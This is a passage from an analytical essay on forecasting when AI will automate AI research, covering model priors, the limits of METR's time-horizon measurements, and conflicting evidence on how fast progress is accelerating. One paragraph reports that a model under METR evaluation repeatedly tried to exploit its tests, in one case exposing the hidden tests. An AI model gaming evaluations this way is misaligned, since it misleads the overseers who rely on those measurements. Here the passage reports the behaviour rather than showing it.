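Assumptions about automation can produce a similar conflict. Suppose that f, the share of tasks AI has automated, was 50% in January 2026, that 1/v is 4.2, and that effective compute had been growing 13-fold a year. Then f would have been 35% in January 2025 and 23% in January 2024, which is hard to reconcile with minimal automation before 2025. If f was instead 25% in January 2026 and 1/v is 1.5, the earlier figures are 6% and 1%. The lack of past automation therefore rules out some combinations of f and 1/v, though it can't test the full model. Pairs this extreme are rare in Kwa's simulations because his triangular priors give little weight to the ends of each range.

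A forecaster can solve this by giving little weight to combinations that imply an impossible past, or by linking the priors from the start. The AI Futures Model links some of its priors by assuming that simulations with rapid improvement in coding also tend to have rapid improvement in research taste. Excluding high values of β would make Kwa's date for automation earlier, while keeping them and assuming slower present growth of A would make it later.

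The assumed fivefold growth also matters less if researchers fit v to observed automation. With the middle values above, changing the growth of A from fivefold to threefold delays 99% automation from 5.7 years to 7.1. But if researchers had measured f/(1 − f) tripling each year, the required 165-fold rise would take 4.6 years at that pace, whether A grew threefold or tenfold. Faster growth in A would mean that a given increase in A had automated less work.

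### The end of the measured series

Forecasts based on time horizon also face a measurement limit. In May 2026, METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A one-month horizon is more than three doublings beyond that, and a one-year horizon is seven. Measurements beyond 16 hours would be the most useful for estimating d, since they would show whether doublings are getting easier.

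Cheating has made the available measurements less reliable. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found more attempts to exploit the tests than in any other public model it had run with the same software. One technique exposed a task's hidden tests. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI barely increased between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but rose steadily outside that range. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This unevenness could produce some of the apparent changes in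 the pace of progress, which would distort estimates of both γ and d.

METR's broader assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. METR had to estimate how long people would take. If its estimates were twice the true values, horizons would look twice as long, and a forecaster would mistake the error for one extra doubling.

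The update also included more open-ended work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. If research requires this kind of judgment, a horizon based on automatically checkable tasks overstates how much of it AI can automate. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it already does. He reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

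Evidence from Anthropic points the other way. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined the company's internal data from August to October and estimated that capabilities on well-defined tasks were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considered that share very uncertain. It also warned that its index could overstate real improvement and that progress in the comparison period might have been unusually slow.

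In August, Kokotajlo of AI Futures gave even odds that an AI able to replace all human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. In November, the AI Futures forecasters all expected it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind this revision, because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR considered most useful.
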